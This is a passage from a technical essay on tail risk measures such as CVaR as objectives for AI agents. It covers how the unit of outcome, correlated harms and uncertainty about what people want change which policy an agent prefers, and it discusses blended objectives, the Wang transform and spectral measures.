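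Harms add up in a larger unit, so the totals over 100 periods average 250 for A and 790 for C. If the periods are independent, their variances also add, and the totals have standard deviations of about 141 for A and 137 for C. If the totals followed a normal distribution, each CVaR would be the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations, or about 541 for A and 1,073 for C.

The figures of 590 and 1,113 in the table come from adding up the probabilities of each combination of disasters and moderate harms. The normal approximation is about 8% too low for A and 4% too low for C because the totals are skewed. A few more disasters than usual can push a total far above its average, whereas a run with no disasters falls short of the average by much less. These errors are small next to the gap between A and C. The approximation would be useless for one or two periods, since it would put A ahead even in a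 single period.

### Why independent harms reach the tail

In the worst 5% of 100-period totals, A averages 5.4 disasters and 5 moderate harms, while C averages 5.1 disasters and 61 moderate harms. The worst totals are those with several disasters, but C's moderate harms add to the better totals too. They therefore raise the whole distribution, and CVaR counts in full a loss that is added to every outcome.

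In general, the mean of a total grows in proportion to the number of independent periods n, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of n. So as n increases, the total's CVaR divided by n approaches the expected loss of one period. An agent that minimises the CVaR of a total over enough periods is therefore almost risk-neutral about each period.

Counting many periods as one outcome limits how many extra moderate harms an agent will accept to avoid one disaster. At α = 5%, there is no limit when each period is a separate outcome. By the normal approximation, an agent that starts from policy A will accept only about 16 extra moderate harms per disaster avoided when an outcome covers 100 periods, and about 10.7 when it covers 10,000, compared with ten for a risk-neutral agent.

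Whether this is an improvement depends on why the designer wanted a tail measure. If the designer believes a disaster is as bad as 100 moderate harms, the CVaR of a total over a long period won't reflect that, because the loss scale sets a disaster equal to only ten moderate harms and aggregation removes most of the extra caution. The designer has to express that belief in the sizes assigned to the losses.

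A level that people approved for one unit may also give the wrong answer for another. When each outcome is a single period, α = 10% makes the agent refuse C but accept policy E, which has 20 more moderate harms for each disaster avoided. When each outcome is the total over 100 independent periods, the same α makes the agent refuse E too, because E's CVaR (about 549) is higher than A's (about 528).

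### Harms that arrive together

These results all assume that the periods are independent. If one draw instead determines all 100 periods, so that they are all disasters, all moderate harms or all harmless, every total is 100 times the loss in a single period. The CVaRs are then 4,600 for A and 4,420 for C, so C again ranks better.

Real periods usually fall between these extremes. Weather and traffic vary from day to day, but a fault in a robot's software can be present every day and in every robot that runs it. Simulating each day separately and adding up the results would miss this, because it would treat one persistent fault as many unrelated events.

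The result also depends on which harms occur together. Suppose a shared fault makes either all 100 periods disasters or none of them, with the same overall frequency of disasters as before, while moderate harms occur independently in runs without the fault. The CVaRs are then about 4,060 for A and 4,250 for C. A has the lower CVaR even though the disasters are as closely linked as possible, because C's moderate harms add up in the runs without the fault, and some of those totals are in the worst 5%. Whether a longer unit brings moderate harms into the tail therefore depends on how those harms are related to one another, as well as on whether disasters cluster.

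### One person's experience

The unit can also be a person. CVaR at α = 5% is then the average loss of the worst-off 5% of the people affected, which makes it sensitive to how harms are distributed among people.

Suppose policy C causes 19 disasters and 600 moderate harms over 1,000 periods in a neighbourhood of 1,000 residents. If each harm falls on a different resident, the CVaR is 44.2, the same as for single periods. If all 600 moderate harms instead fall on the 30 residents who live beside the robot's depot, 20 each, each of those residents has a total loss of 200, twice that of a disaster. If the disasters still fall on 19 other people, the CVaR rises to 158.

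The total harm is 7,900 in both cases, so a measure based on the neighbourhood's total would show no difference, and neither would one based on single periods. But a per-person measure can ignore a moderate harm that is spread thinly over hundreds of people. Which limitation matters more depends on whether repeated harm to one person is worse than the same total harm spread over many, and the answer may be different for a blocked pavement and a late parcel.

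### What an agent's objective counts

In reinforcement learning, the form of the objective determines what counts as one outcome. The same α has quite different meanings in three forms of the objective.

In the usual form, one outcome is the total harm over one episode, and α is a share of episodes. Moderate harms that accumulate independently within an episode can put its total in the tail, as in the 100-period totals, but harms in separate episodes are never added together. A developer who shortens episodes to speed up training may therefore turn an agent that prefers A into one that prefers C.

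Discounting later harms also shortens the time that effectively counts as one outcome. If periods are independent and the discount factor is 0.9 per period, a discounted total over infinitely many periods varies, relative to its mean, about as much as an undiscounted total over 19 periods. With a factor of 0.99, the equivalent is 199 periods.

**CVaR can be applied afresh at each step.** The agent works backwards, calculating the CVaR of the last period's loss. It adds that figure to each possible loss in the period before, takes the CVaR of the result, and repeats this back to the first period. This is called a *nested* or dynamic risk measure. It lets the agent evaluate the future from any point without keeping a record of past losses, and the agent will not later want to abandon its plan.

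For policy A, the last period contributes 46. If the periods are independent, it contributes 46 whatever happens in the period before, so the nested figure for two periods is 46 + 46 = 92. The CVaR of the two-period total is only 83.0. After 100 periods, the nested figures reach 4,600 for A and 4,420 for C, the same as if all the periods shared one draw. Under A, a total of 4,600 would require roughly 46 disasters in 100 periods, when the average is two.

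The figure becomes so extreme because each step takes the tail of a tail. However long the agent operates, its moderate harms never add up in a way that makes it prefer A. The nested version retains the single-period indifference in full, although its much higher figures might lead a designer to expect it to be the safer choice.

In the long-run measure of Wang and colleagues, one outcome is the cost of a single operating period once the system has settled into a steady pattern, so the tail level α is a share of periods. If a period is a day, α = 5% covers about the worst 18 days in a year. They recommend this measure when the aim is to control how often costly periods occur and how costly they are.

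If the delivery robot's periods are independent, the long-run CVaR equals the single-period one, so C ranks best over any length of operation. The measure also doesn't distinguish isolated high-loss periods from clusters, as Wang and colleagues point out. Five disasters spread over a year give the same figure as five in one week. These outcomes are different for a firm that needs time to repair the damage, or for a resident who meets the robot every day that week.

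Their proofs also assume that the system can get from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps, with at least some minimum probability. This assumption suits a machine that the operator can replace, but it rules out irreversible disasters.

A designer can tell these forms apart by calculating the chosen measure on one simulated record of the agent's operation, then shuffling the periods and calculating it again. The long-run figure will not change. If the CVaR of weekly totals falls sharply after shuffling, bad periods were clustered, which the long-run measure did not show.

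### The largest event and the year's total

Insurers have long dealt with a version of this problem. Their catastrophe models simulate thousands of years of storms, earthquakes and fires, and summarise each year in two ways. *Occurrence* measures use the largest loss from a single event that year, and *aggregate* measures use the total loss from all events.

Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, illustrate the difference with four simulated years. The first and fourth years each have one event with a loss of 100, the second has none, and the third has two events with losses of 500 and 300. In the third year, the occurrence loss is 500 and the aggregate loss is 800. They explain that the two measures agree if no year can have more than one event, and can be very different when two or more are likely.

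Under A and C, several events are almost certain over 100 independent periods. The largest loss is a disaster in 86.7% of cases under A and 85.3% under C. An occurrence version of CVaR is therefore 100 for both policies at any α up to 85.3%, and slightly lower for C at higher α. No α would make it lower for A, because it includes at most one harm, however many occur.

According to the documentation for aggregate, an actuarial software library, insurers usually manage catastrophe risk with reinsurance that covers the losses from one event, so they want to know how often a single event will exceed the level at which the reinsurance starts to pay. But a series of storms that each stay below that level can cost an insurer a great deal without triggering any payment.

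Frequent events account for much of the cost. In *Global insured catastrophe losses now expected to average $171 billion annually*, the catastrophe modelling company Verisk estimates that severe thunderstorms make up 40% of that average and tropical cyclones 27%. In 2025 no hurricane made landfall in the continental United States, yet insured losses worldwide still exceeded $100 billion. Thunderstorm losses that year averaged $771 million per event, according to Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026).

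Insurers call smaller, more frequent disasters *secondary perils*, but the category also includes some very large events. Revista Apólice's *Riscos secundários dominam perdas globais em 2025* (2026) reports that Swiss Re attributes 92% of the $107 billion of insured losses in 2025 to secondary perils. About $40 billion of that came from the Los Angeles wildfires alone. The $51 billion from severe thunderstorms, nearly half of all insured losses that year, is a better guide to the cost of frequent mid-sized events.

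Reinsurers raised the level at which their cover begins in January 2023, which S&P Global says left insurers with a far bigger share of the losses from smaller, more frequent catastrophes. Recamara (2026), in *Reinsurance still built for the big one as secondary perils drive most*, reports a similar complaint from the reinsurance firm Marsh Re. Severe thunderstorms have cost US insurers more than $30 billion every year since 2020, while reinsurance and capital models are still built around rare hurricanes. These losses still appear in insurers' accounts, but an occurrence measure used alone to train an agent would leave them out.

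Verisk's figures also show why adding up the tail figures for smaller units doesn't give the tail figure for a larger one. The average annual losses for its five regions sum to $170 billion, which matches the worldwide average apart from rounding. Their one-in-100-year losses sum to $694 billion, but the worldwide one-in-100-year loss is $477 billion, because the regions rarely all have a terrible year at once. The nested measure similarly adds up tail figures across time.

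### One decision or all of them

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whose point of view should determine what counts as one outcome. An artificial agent could be deciding on behalf of the individual user, who faces one decision at a time, or on behalf of the designer or regulator, who in effect makes thousands of decisions at once by choosing a policy. Thoma argues that these two points of view call for different attitudes to risk.

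In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and she thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer must make the same choice for 100 independent cases, insisting on the certain rescue seems unreasonably cautious, because the risky option saves 150 people on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 people the certain option would save.

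CVaR at α = 5% reproduces this reversal. In a single case, the worst 5% of outcomes average one person saved for the certain rescue and none for the risky one. Across 100 cases, they average 100 people saved for the certain rescue and about 119 for the risky one.

In Thoma's second example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. She expects many people to stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. An agent using CVaR stays only when α is below 0.2%. At 5%, even for a single decision, the tail contains every possible death, so the agent changes lanes, as a risk-neutral one would. Over 100,000 independent decisions, changing lanes causes 200 deaths on average and staying causes 300.

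Thoma concludes that an agent acting for the designer or regulator should be risk-neutral in individual decisions, because this almost certainly leads to better results overall. She doesn't claim that this point of view is always right. Adopting it takes choices away from users in matters where reasonable people disagree about risk, and users may have to live with the consequences of decisions they would not have made. But if agents act for individual users instead, the overall results will almost certainly be worse.

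"Almost certainly" depends on the outcomes being independent, an assumption Thoma states in both examples. If the rescue centre's estimates all came from one model with a shared error, the 100 risky rescues might succeed or fail together, saving 300 people or none. A designer would then have a reason to be cautious even about the total.

For a company that runs one policy across a fleet, a sensible starting point is to measure the fleet's total harm over a period long enough for ordinary harms to accumulate, and to simulate a flaw common to every robot as one that can affect them all at once. The total then includes both the many late parcels and blocked pavements and the harm from fleet-wide faults. If some residents bear far more of the harm than others, the company also needs a per-person figure, because a low total can still include a lot of harm to the people who live beside the depot.

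## Applying a tail measure to uncertainty about what people want

A company that runs one policy across a fleet of robots has to worry about flaws that every robot shares. The most pervasive is a wrong goal, because an agent that has misunderstood what people want makes the same mistake in every run, however skilled it is. Some researchers therefore apply CVaR to the agent's uncertainty about its goal. The tail then contains the worst α share of hypotheses about what people want, instead of the worst days or runs, and the agent can ignore harm it would do under all the other hypotheses.

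### Why guard against the worst hypotheses?

An agent often has to work out a goal from examples. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it watches an expert and looks for a reward function, a rule for scoring situations and actions, that would explain the expert's behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that many reward functions fit equally well even when the expert's policy is known perfectly, and that these can call for different behaviour in a new environment. Bayesian methods keep all the candidates and use the demonstrations to give each one a probability. Together, these probabilities form the *posterior*.

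The agent still has to choose one policy. It can minimise its expected loss over the posterior, but it may then do very badly if an unlikely hypothesis is right. It can instead prepare for the worst hypothesis, however improbable, but this tends to make it overly cautious. CVaR is a compromise between the two. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) illustrates the need for a compromise with a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object in the road and a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should treat the object as a hazard, but a wrong guess by the vacuum cleaner would do much less harm.

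Uncertainty about the goal also differs from uncertainty about tomorrow's traffic. Rigter's thesis uses the standard terms *epistemic* for uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, and *aleatoric* for uncertainty that comes from chance, which remains however much the agent learns. A wrong goal is an epistemic problem, and its harms don't average out over many runs.

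### Twenty hypotheses and two actions

Suppose an agent has 20 equally likely hypotheses about what people want and must choose between two actions.

| Action | Loss under each of 19 hypotheses | Loss under the last hypothesis | Expected loss | CVaR at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 50 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Y | 40 | 45 | 40.25 | 45 |

At α = 5%, the tail consists of one hypothesis in 20, so CVaR depends only on the worst hypothesis for each action. The agent that minimises CVaR picks Y, which is worse than X under 19 of the 20 hypotheses. It would even choose an action that loses 49 under all 20 hypotheses over X.

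In most senses, Y is the more dangerous choice. Its expected loss is 16 times that of X, and it is certain to cause a loss of at least 40, whereas X has a 95% chance of causing none. A risk-neutral agent would choose Y only if it were at least 89% sure of the last hypothesis. But Y's largest possible loss is 45, compared with 50 for X. If people could recover from a loss of 45 but not from one of 50, that difference might justify choosing Y.

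Counting many decisions as one outcome can bring ordinary harms into the tail when they are independent, but it doesn't help here because the decisions all share the same unknown goal. Over 1,000 decisions, X loses 50,000 in total under the last hypothesis and nothing under the others, while Y loses at least 40,000 under every hypothesis. The CVaR agent still picks Y.

The agent may also see no value in learning which hypothesis is right. Suppose it could ask someone and then take the better action. It would lose nothing under 19 hypotheses and 45 under the last, an expected loss of 2.25. Its CVaR would be 45, the same as if it had chosen Y without asking, so it would refuse to ask if asking added any loss.

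This is an awkward result, because a large part of the appeal of keeping an agent uncertain is that it can learn more. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a posterior over rewards to choose where the expert's next demonstration should start, so that the agent learns as much as possible from it. A designer who judged such questions by their effect on CVaR would find this one worthless.

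### Blending the tail with the average

Brown and colleagues' method, known as BROIL, minimises a weighted sum. In terms of losses, the objective is

λ × expected loss + (1−λ) × CVaR,

where both terms are taken over the posterior on rewards. At λ = 1 the agent is risk-neutral, and at λ = 0 it minimises CVaR alone. In the 20-hypothesis example, any λ above about 0.12 is enough to make it choose X.

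Brown and colleagues solve the problem by linear programming when the environment is small and the agent knows how it works. Their first experiment concerns a factory machine that passes through four states as it ages. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very costly, which grows as the machine ages. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the agent's prior beliefs and set α at 1% (0.99 in their notation), so the tail contained the worst 20.

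The risk-neutral agent never replaced any parts. The agent with λ = 0 always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes did so in the two states before it. Between these extremes, the agent replaced parts more often as λ fell. Brown and colleagues found that accepting a slightly lower average return greatly improved CVaR, which is the kind of result supporters of tail measures hope for.

In the second experiment, the agent saw one demonstration of someone crossing a grid of white and red cells without touching the red ones. It couldn't tell how bad red was, or whether to take a shortcut through red from places the demonstrator never visited. At α = 5%, BROIL gave better combinations of average return and CVaR than two earlier methods, one risk-neutral and one designed for the worst case. But Brown and colleagues scored every method on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised for.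 The comparison therefore shows that BROIL hedges well among the goals it considered, but not how it would perform if the true goal were missing from them.

They don't recommend λ = 0 for general use. They write that ignoring the average can produce absurdly cautious behaviour, even in risky settings. For example, a self-driving car might never merge onto a busy motorway.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to agents that learn by trial and error. For the CVaR part of the objective, each update uses only the reward hypotheses under which the current policy does worst. In one task, a robot could save time by crossing a grey area. Crossing gained it 5 points on average, but under one hypothesis, which had a probability of 5%, the penalty was 500. The robot drove straight through when λ was high and took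 a long way round when it was low. At λ = 0 training became unstable, and the resulting policy had a worse average and a worse CVaR than the policy at λ = 0.2.

The tests with human demonstrations are better evidence for caution, because they measured success at the intended task. A simulated robot had to learn from only three comparisons between demonstrations to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. With α = 5% and λ = 0.8, it collected 8.4 pieces per run and spent 0.1 steps in the border. An agent that optimised average reward under the same posterior collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there.

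The average reward function valued staying in the white area about as much as picking up rubbish, so the second agent had little incentive to pick up rubbish. But many of the individual hypotheses gave the white area a negative value. An agent that also had to do well under those hypotheses could score well only by collecting rubbish, so in this case hedging led it to the right goal.

The hedged agent also did best in a reaching task and an Atari boxing game. However, Javed and colleagues used a different λ in each of the three tasks (0.8, 0.15 and 0.3), and for the rubbish and boxing tasks they report results for the best value they tried. A designer who must fix λ before deployment may not do as well.

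### Mixing uncertainty with chance

BROIL averages over chance within each hypothesis before applying the tail measure. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) instead combines uncertainty and chance in one distribution. The rewards are known, but how the environment responds to the agent's actions is uncertain. The agent starts with probabilities over possible models of the environment, updates them as it acts, and accounts for this learning when it plans. A run can go badly because of a bad true model, bad luck, or both, and CVaR covers the worst α share of runs, whatever the cause.

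They prove that the imaginary adversary now divides its budget of 1/α between the two sources. At α = 5%, the budget is 20, so the adversary could, for example, make a bad model five times as likely and a run of bad luck within that model four times as likely.

The order of these operations matters a lot for moderate harms, as policies A, B and C show. Suppose disasters occur only under one hypothesis, which has a 10% probability. Under that hypothesis, they happen in 20% of periods with A or B and in 19% with C. Each policy's rate of moderate harms is the same under every hypothesis, at 5% of periods with A and 60% with B or C. The overall frequencies are then the same as before.

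| Policy | CVaR of the expected loss under each hypothesis | CVaR of the mixed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20.5 | 46 |
| B | 26 | 46 |
| C | 25 | 44.2 |

Averaging within each hypothesis first makes A the best policy. B's expected loss and CVaR are both 5.5 higher than A's, because B's frequent moderate harms also count toward the average under the bad hypothesis. Mixing the hypotheses into one distribution instead gives the original single-period distribution, so A and B tie again and C ranks ahead of both.

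Averaging over chance first can miss harms too, because it counts only what happens under the worst hypotheses. If all of B's extra moderate harms occurred when the disaster hypothesis was false, B would tie with A at 20.5. Averaging first also treats a 20% chance of losing 100 as a certain loss of 20, which may not suit someone who fears the disaster itself. A reviewer should therefore check whether an algorithm averages over chance before or after it selects the tail.

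The mixed version greatly reduced average returns in both problems that Rigter and colleagues tested. In a betting game with six rounds and an unknown chance of winning, the risk-neutral agent finished with 59.36 units on average, while the cautious agent, with α = 3%, finished with the 10 units it started with. In a driving task with unknown traffic, the cautious agent raised the average return of its worst 3% of runs from 5.56 to 23.51, but its overall average fell from 50.16 to 29.56. In total, the other 97% of runs lost about 39 units for each unit gained in the tail.

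Some cautious agents consider a larger share of outcomes. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, pool predictions from several learned models and score each plan by the worst half of them, a level they chose by rule of thumb. They report higher rewards and fewer catastrophic failures than rival methods in unfamiliar simulated environments. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR when both the rewards and the environment's responses are uncertain.

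### How someone lists and weights the hypotheses

The probabilities assigned to possible goals depend on which hypotheses someone wrote down and how much weight each received. No record exists of how often each goal is the true one, whereas weather records can show how often it snows.

If the designer replaces one of the 19 hypotheses under which X is harmless with four slightly different versions and gives all 23 hypotheses equal weight, the probability of the one hypothesis under which X is harmful falls from 5% to about 4.3%. The CVaR of X is then 43.5 and that of Y is 44.3, so the agent switches to X, although nobody has learned anything new about what people want. The agent would not have switched if the designer had divided the original 5% among the four versions.

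Equal weights on a continuous range of reward functions cause a similar difficulty. A common choice is to treat every reward between −1 and +1 as equally likely in every situation. This looks neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli show that it makes some behaviours more likely than others to be the expert's best policy. They propose priors that treat all behaviours equally, and use them to find an average policy rather than to guard against a tail.

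The choice of prior matters most in situations that the expert never faced. In Javed and colleagues' reaching task, the agent inferred values from −1 to +1 for the uncertain region. No demonstration entered that region, so the worst of those values came from the assumptions. Bajgar and colleagues make it easier to compute a posterior in large problems, including two Atari games, but they advise training it on situations beyond the demonstrations, where an estimate of uncertainty is most useful.

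### Putting rewards on one scale

A loss of 50 under one hypothesis is worse than a loss of 45 under another only if both are measured in the same unit. Behaviour alone usually can't show that they are, because multiplying a reward function by any positive number leaves its best policy unchanged.

In the 20-hypothesis example, reducing all losses under the last hypothesis by more than 20% makes the CVaR agent switch from Y to X. The risk-neutral agent also needs a common unit, because it adds up losses from different hypotheses. But it would change its choice here only if the losses under the last hypothesis were more than 152 times as large.

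CVaR also requires losses to be measured from the same zero point under every hypothesis, which expected loss does not. Subtracting the same amount from both actions' losses under the last hypothesis can't change which action has the lower expected loss, but if the amount is more than 10, the CVaR agent switches to X.

Researchers usually fix the scale by convention. Brown and colleagues give the weights in every reward function the same overall length. Lazzati and Metelli explain that worst-case methods must limit rewards, because otherwise the worst case is infinitely bad for every policy. They add that it is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces. If rewards are confined to a fixed range, a hypothesis that one mistake would be catastrophic can't have much more at stake than a hypothesis that nothing matters much.

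One way to choose the zero point is to measure *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best available action under each hypothesis. X has a regret of 0 under 19 hypotheses and 5 under the last. Y has a regret of 40 under those 19 and 0 under the last. At α = 5%, the CVaR of regret is 5 for X and 40 for Y, so an agent that minimises it sensibly chooses X.

Brown and colleagues tested a version that measures regret relative to the demonstrator instead of absolute loss. In their grid, with the same posterior and the same α, the pure CVaR agent took a shortcut through a red cell when it used absolute loss but avoided red completely when it used regret. They explain that the worst hypotheses for absolute loss gave white cells high losses too, so a short route through red was the better hedge. Under regret, any step onto red looked risky because the demonstrator had visited only white cells.

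Measuring regret against a demonstrator works well only if the demonstrator chooses well. If the person in the 20-hypothesis example had chosen Y, the agent would choose Y too, because X would be worse than the demonstration under one of the hypotheses.

### Pessimism about learned rewards in language models

Developers of language models face this kind of uncertainty when they train a *reward model* to predict which responses people prefer. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and found that the models' scores for the same response varied widely. They propose limiting how far the language model moves from its starting behaviour where the reward estimate is uncertain.

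In a simulated choice among three responses, ordinary optimisation had a 39% chance of producing a policy worse than picking at random. The tail-focused method reduced this to 0.15%, though the ordinary policy may earn more reward when the reward estimates are accurate. The method also treats the starting model as the safe option, so any moderate harm that model already does is included in the baseline.

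*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) has the model generate several responses and selects the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. This is close to using VaR over reward estimates. When errors are roughly normal, both are milder than CVaR over a short list of hypotheses, because they start from the full average and subtract a penalty proportional to the uncertainty. With a penalty of 2.06 standard deviations, which matches CVaR at 5% for a normal distribution, X would score 25 and Y 42.5.

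Pessimism can still hurt performance. *UBP2* (2026), a study of agents that learn from human preferences, tested a planner that avoided plans whose results its models were unsure about. Its success rate fell on all four simulated robot tasks, from 77.7% to 30.8% on one but only from 89.5% to 85.9% on another. The suggested explanation is that uncertainty in this system marks things worth exploring and is a poor indicator of danger.

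Some risk-averse training of language models doesn't address uncertainty about goals. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) both apply CVaR to the responses that score worst under a single reward model. This may prevent some very bad responses, but if the reward model is wrong about what people want, it will also be wrong about which responses are worst.

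### When a small chance of a terrible goal justifies the cost

A defender of CVaR can reply that the example makes the stakes too small. If the last hypothesis is that X would kill someone, a 5% chance that it is right is a good reason to accept a lot of inconvenience. Rigter's thesis makes a similar case with a medical treatment that works best for most patients but badly harms a few. A milder treatment may be preferable, even if most patients do slightly worse on it.

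The reply is sound, but a risk-neutral agent can often act on it too. If X's loss under the last hypothesis were above 805, X would have the higher expected loss and both agents would choose Y. They disagree only when that loss is between 45 and 805. To defend Y in those cases, someone has to argue that the loss scale understates the catastrophe or that its probability could be well above 5%. Either could be true, especially when the designer has limited all rewards to a fixed range.

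The defender's argument also depends on Y preventing the catastrophe. But in the original example, Y loses 45 under the last hypothesis and X loses 50, so if one of those is a disaster, the other probably is too. By choosing Y, the agent accepts a loss of 40 under every other hypothesis to reduce its loss under the last one by only 5.

Now add an action Z, such as stopping and waiting for instructions, that loses 5 under every hypothesis. Its expected loss and CVaR are both 5, so the CVaR agent prefers it to both X and Y. Z's expected loss is 2.5 higher than X's, but Z avoids X's 5% chance of losing 50. Many people would call choosing Z reasonable caution, but the risk-neutral agent would reject it. A designer who wants CVaR over goals to produce this kind of caution should therefore give the agent an action like Z, with a small loss under every plausible goal.

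## Changing the objective so that common harms count

Giving an agent a safe action, such as stopping to wait for instructions, can improve its choices without changing its objective. The designer can also change the objective so that ordinary harms count. This isn't always necessary, because a tail measure may be suitable for a narrower task than choosing a policy.

### When a tail measure is enough

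An insurer expects to pay ordinary claims out of premiums and investment income. The actuary Wang describes its capital as a cushion for when these fall short. CVaR is suited to deciding how large the cushion should be, because the size needed depends on how severe losses can be in a bad year and depends little on the number of mid-sized claims in a good one. Wang thinks even VaR may be meaningful to executives, whose main concern is whether a shortfall happens at all.

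A tail measure also works as a limit when another objective handles ordinary losses. Suppose an agent minimises expected loss but must keep its CVaR at α = 5% below 47. Policies A and C both qualify, at 46 and 44.2, and the agent chooses A because its expected loss is 2.5 and C's is 7.9. With a limit of 45, A would not qualify, and the agent would choose C if it had no other option. It would prefer policy F, which has the same CVaR as C but an expected loss of 2.8. Per 1,000 periods, F has one fewer disaster than A and only 40 more moderate harms.

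Insurers do something similar when they judge a business by its return on risk-adjusted capital, which is profit divided by the capital its risks require. Everyday losses lower the profit and tail losses raise the required capital, so both count. Everyday losses stop counting when someone makes the tail measure the whole objective, whether for a trained agent or for a manager whose bonus depends only on reducing the required capital.

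If the worst outcomes are irreversible and the moderate ones can be put right, perhaps the agent should still prevent the worst ones, however many moderate harms result. Some losses are permanent, such as a death or the collapse of a firm, whereas money can make up for a late parcel.

This argument holds only if someone pays the compensation to the people harmed and the cost is counted somewhere. If putting each moderate harm right costs 10, C's extra 550 harms per 1,000 periods cost the company an extra 5,500. If the objective omits that cost, it is no better than one that ignores the harm itself. The moderate harms must also not add up to permanent harm. A company can compensate a resident for one blocked pavement, but the resident may move away after a year of them.

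The priority also has to be absolute. Anyone who counts a death as equal to some finite number of late parcels can build that ratio into the loss scale and minimise expected loss. Only someone who would accept any number of late parcels to make a death even slightly less likely needs an objective that puts no limit on that trade.

Finally, the tail has to contain the irreversible outcomes and little else. At α = 5% it also contains too many other outcomes, so policy D beats A without preventing any disasters. A much smaller α doesn't help, because disasters then fill the tail and the agent gains nothing by making them slightly rarer.

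Few problems meet all these conditions. For those that do, a limit on the probability of the irreversible outcome expresses the aim more directly than CVaR does, and policies within that limit can then be ranked by expected loss.

### Adding the average back

The simplest repair is the blended objective that Brown and colleagues applied to uncertain goals:

(1−w) × expected loss + w × CVaR.

Here w is the weight on the tail, so it equals one minus their λ.

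At α = 5%, A scores 2.5(1−w) + 46w and C scores 7.9(1−w) + 44.2w. C is better by 1.8 in the tail and worse by 5.4 on average, so the agent chooses C when w is above 0.75 and A when w is below 0.75.

The blend also puts a ceiling on the number of extra moderate harms the agent will accept, starting from A, for each disaster it avoids. That number is

10 + 180 × w/(1−w).

The 10 is the risk-neutral rate, and the 180 comes from the tail. Replacing a disaster there with a moderate harm reduces the loss by 90 units, which CVaR multiplies by 20 to give 1,800. Each moderate harm outside the tail adds 10 units, and 1,800 divided by 10 is 180. The ceiling is 190 at w = 0.5 and 1,630 at w = 0.9. A designer who has already agreed on a ceiling can solve for w. For example, a ceiling of 100 requires w = 1/3.

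No choice of α will make a CVaR agent accept F and refuse C, but a blended objective with α = 5% will for any w between about 0.14 and 0.75.

Lexicographic optimisation, which uses the average only to break ties, is a weaker fix because it settles the tie between A and B but still lets the agent choose C.

The blend needs little new software. A learner that minimises CVaR through a trial threshold gives no weight to losses below the threshold and a weight of 1/α to each unit above it. With the blend, the weights are 1−w for each unit below and 1−w + w/α for each unit above, or 0.5 and 10.5 at w = 0.5 and α = 5%. The long-run method of Wang and colleagues uses such a threshold to penalise losses in each operating period, and their extension to mean cost produces an objective of this kind. Because the blend penalises every loss, making a harm rarer improves the score even when that harm fills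 the whole tail, so training is less likely to stall.

Blending gives up some tail safety. In Rigter and colleagues' simulated shop at α = 2%, a blend with w below about a third ranks the risk-neutral plan ahead of the two-stage one, even though the risk-neutral plan loses an average of 16 in the worst runs. A shop that couldn't survive that loss would need a larger w or a separate limit on the tail. In their betting game at the same α, the blend ranks the risk-neutral plan above never betting for any w below 0.88.

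### The Wang transform

Wang's own repair is the measure that gave the insurer in his ten-scenario example a reason to prevent smaller losses. It changes the probabilities instead of adding a second term. For every loss x, it replaces G(x), the probability of exceeding x, with

G*(x) = Φ[ Φ⁻¹(G(x)) + λ ].

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into z. The designer chooses a confidence level and sets λ to Φ⁻¹ of that level, so λ is 1.645 at 95%. The risk is the expected loss under the new probabilities.

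Under A, the transform raises the probability of any loss from 7% to 56.7% and the probability of a loss above 10 from 2% to 34.1%. The first 10 units of loss contribute 5.7 and the next 90 contribute 30.7, for a total of 36.4. Under C, the two probabilities rise from 61.9% to 97.4% and from 1.9% to 33.4%, which gives a total of 39.8. B scores 40.5, so A ranks ahead of both.

When losses are normally distributed, the result equals VaR at the same confidence level, which gives designers who know VaR a familiar reference point. They may be surprised, though, by how it weights the two ends of the distribution. At 95% confidence, a one-in-a-million outcome counts as if its chance were about one in 1,000, whereas CVaR at α = 5% multiplies any probability by at most 20. A small extra loss in a median period counts for about a quarter of what it adds to expected loss, and the weight falls towards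 zero in better periods.

Wang thought the transform adjusted too little for extreme outcomes. He proposed replacing the outer Φ with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails, and reported that this version fits catastrophe bond prices well. But it inflates the probabilities of the very best outcomes as well as the worst, so over part of the range its weights fall as outcomes get worse, and the measure isn't coherent. That may not matter for explaining what investors pay, but it makes the simpler original transform a better choice for a safety objective.

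### Spectral measures

CVaR, the blend and the simpler Wang transform are all weighted averages of quantiles. If φ(u) is the weight on the u-quantile q(u), then

risk = area under φ(u) × q(u) between u = 0 and u = 1.

Acerbi called such a measure *spectral* when its weights meet the conditions for coherence. He built the family by mixing CVaRs at different levels. These mixtures are coherent because any weighted average of coherent measures is coherent. The blend is one of the simplest mixtures, since expected loss is CVaR at α = 100%. A designer could add a third level, such as 20%, to make the weights rise more gradually.

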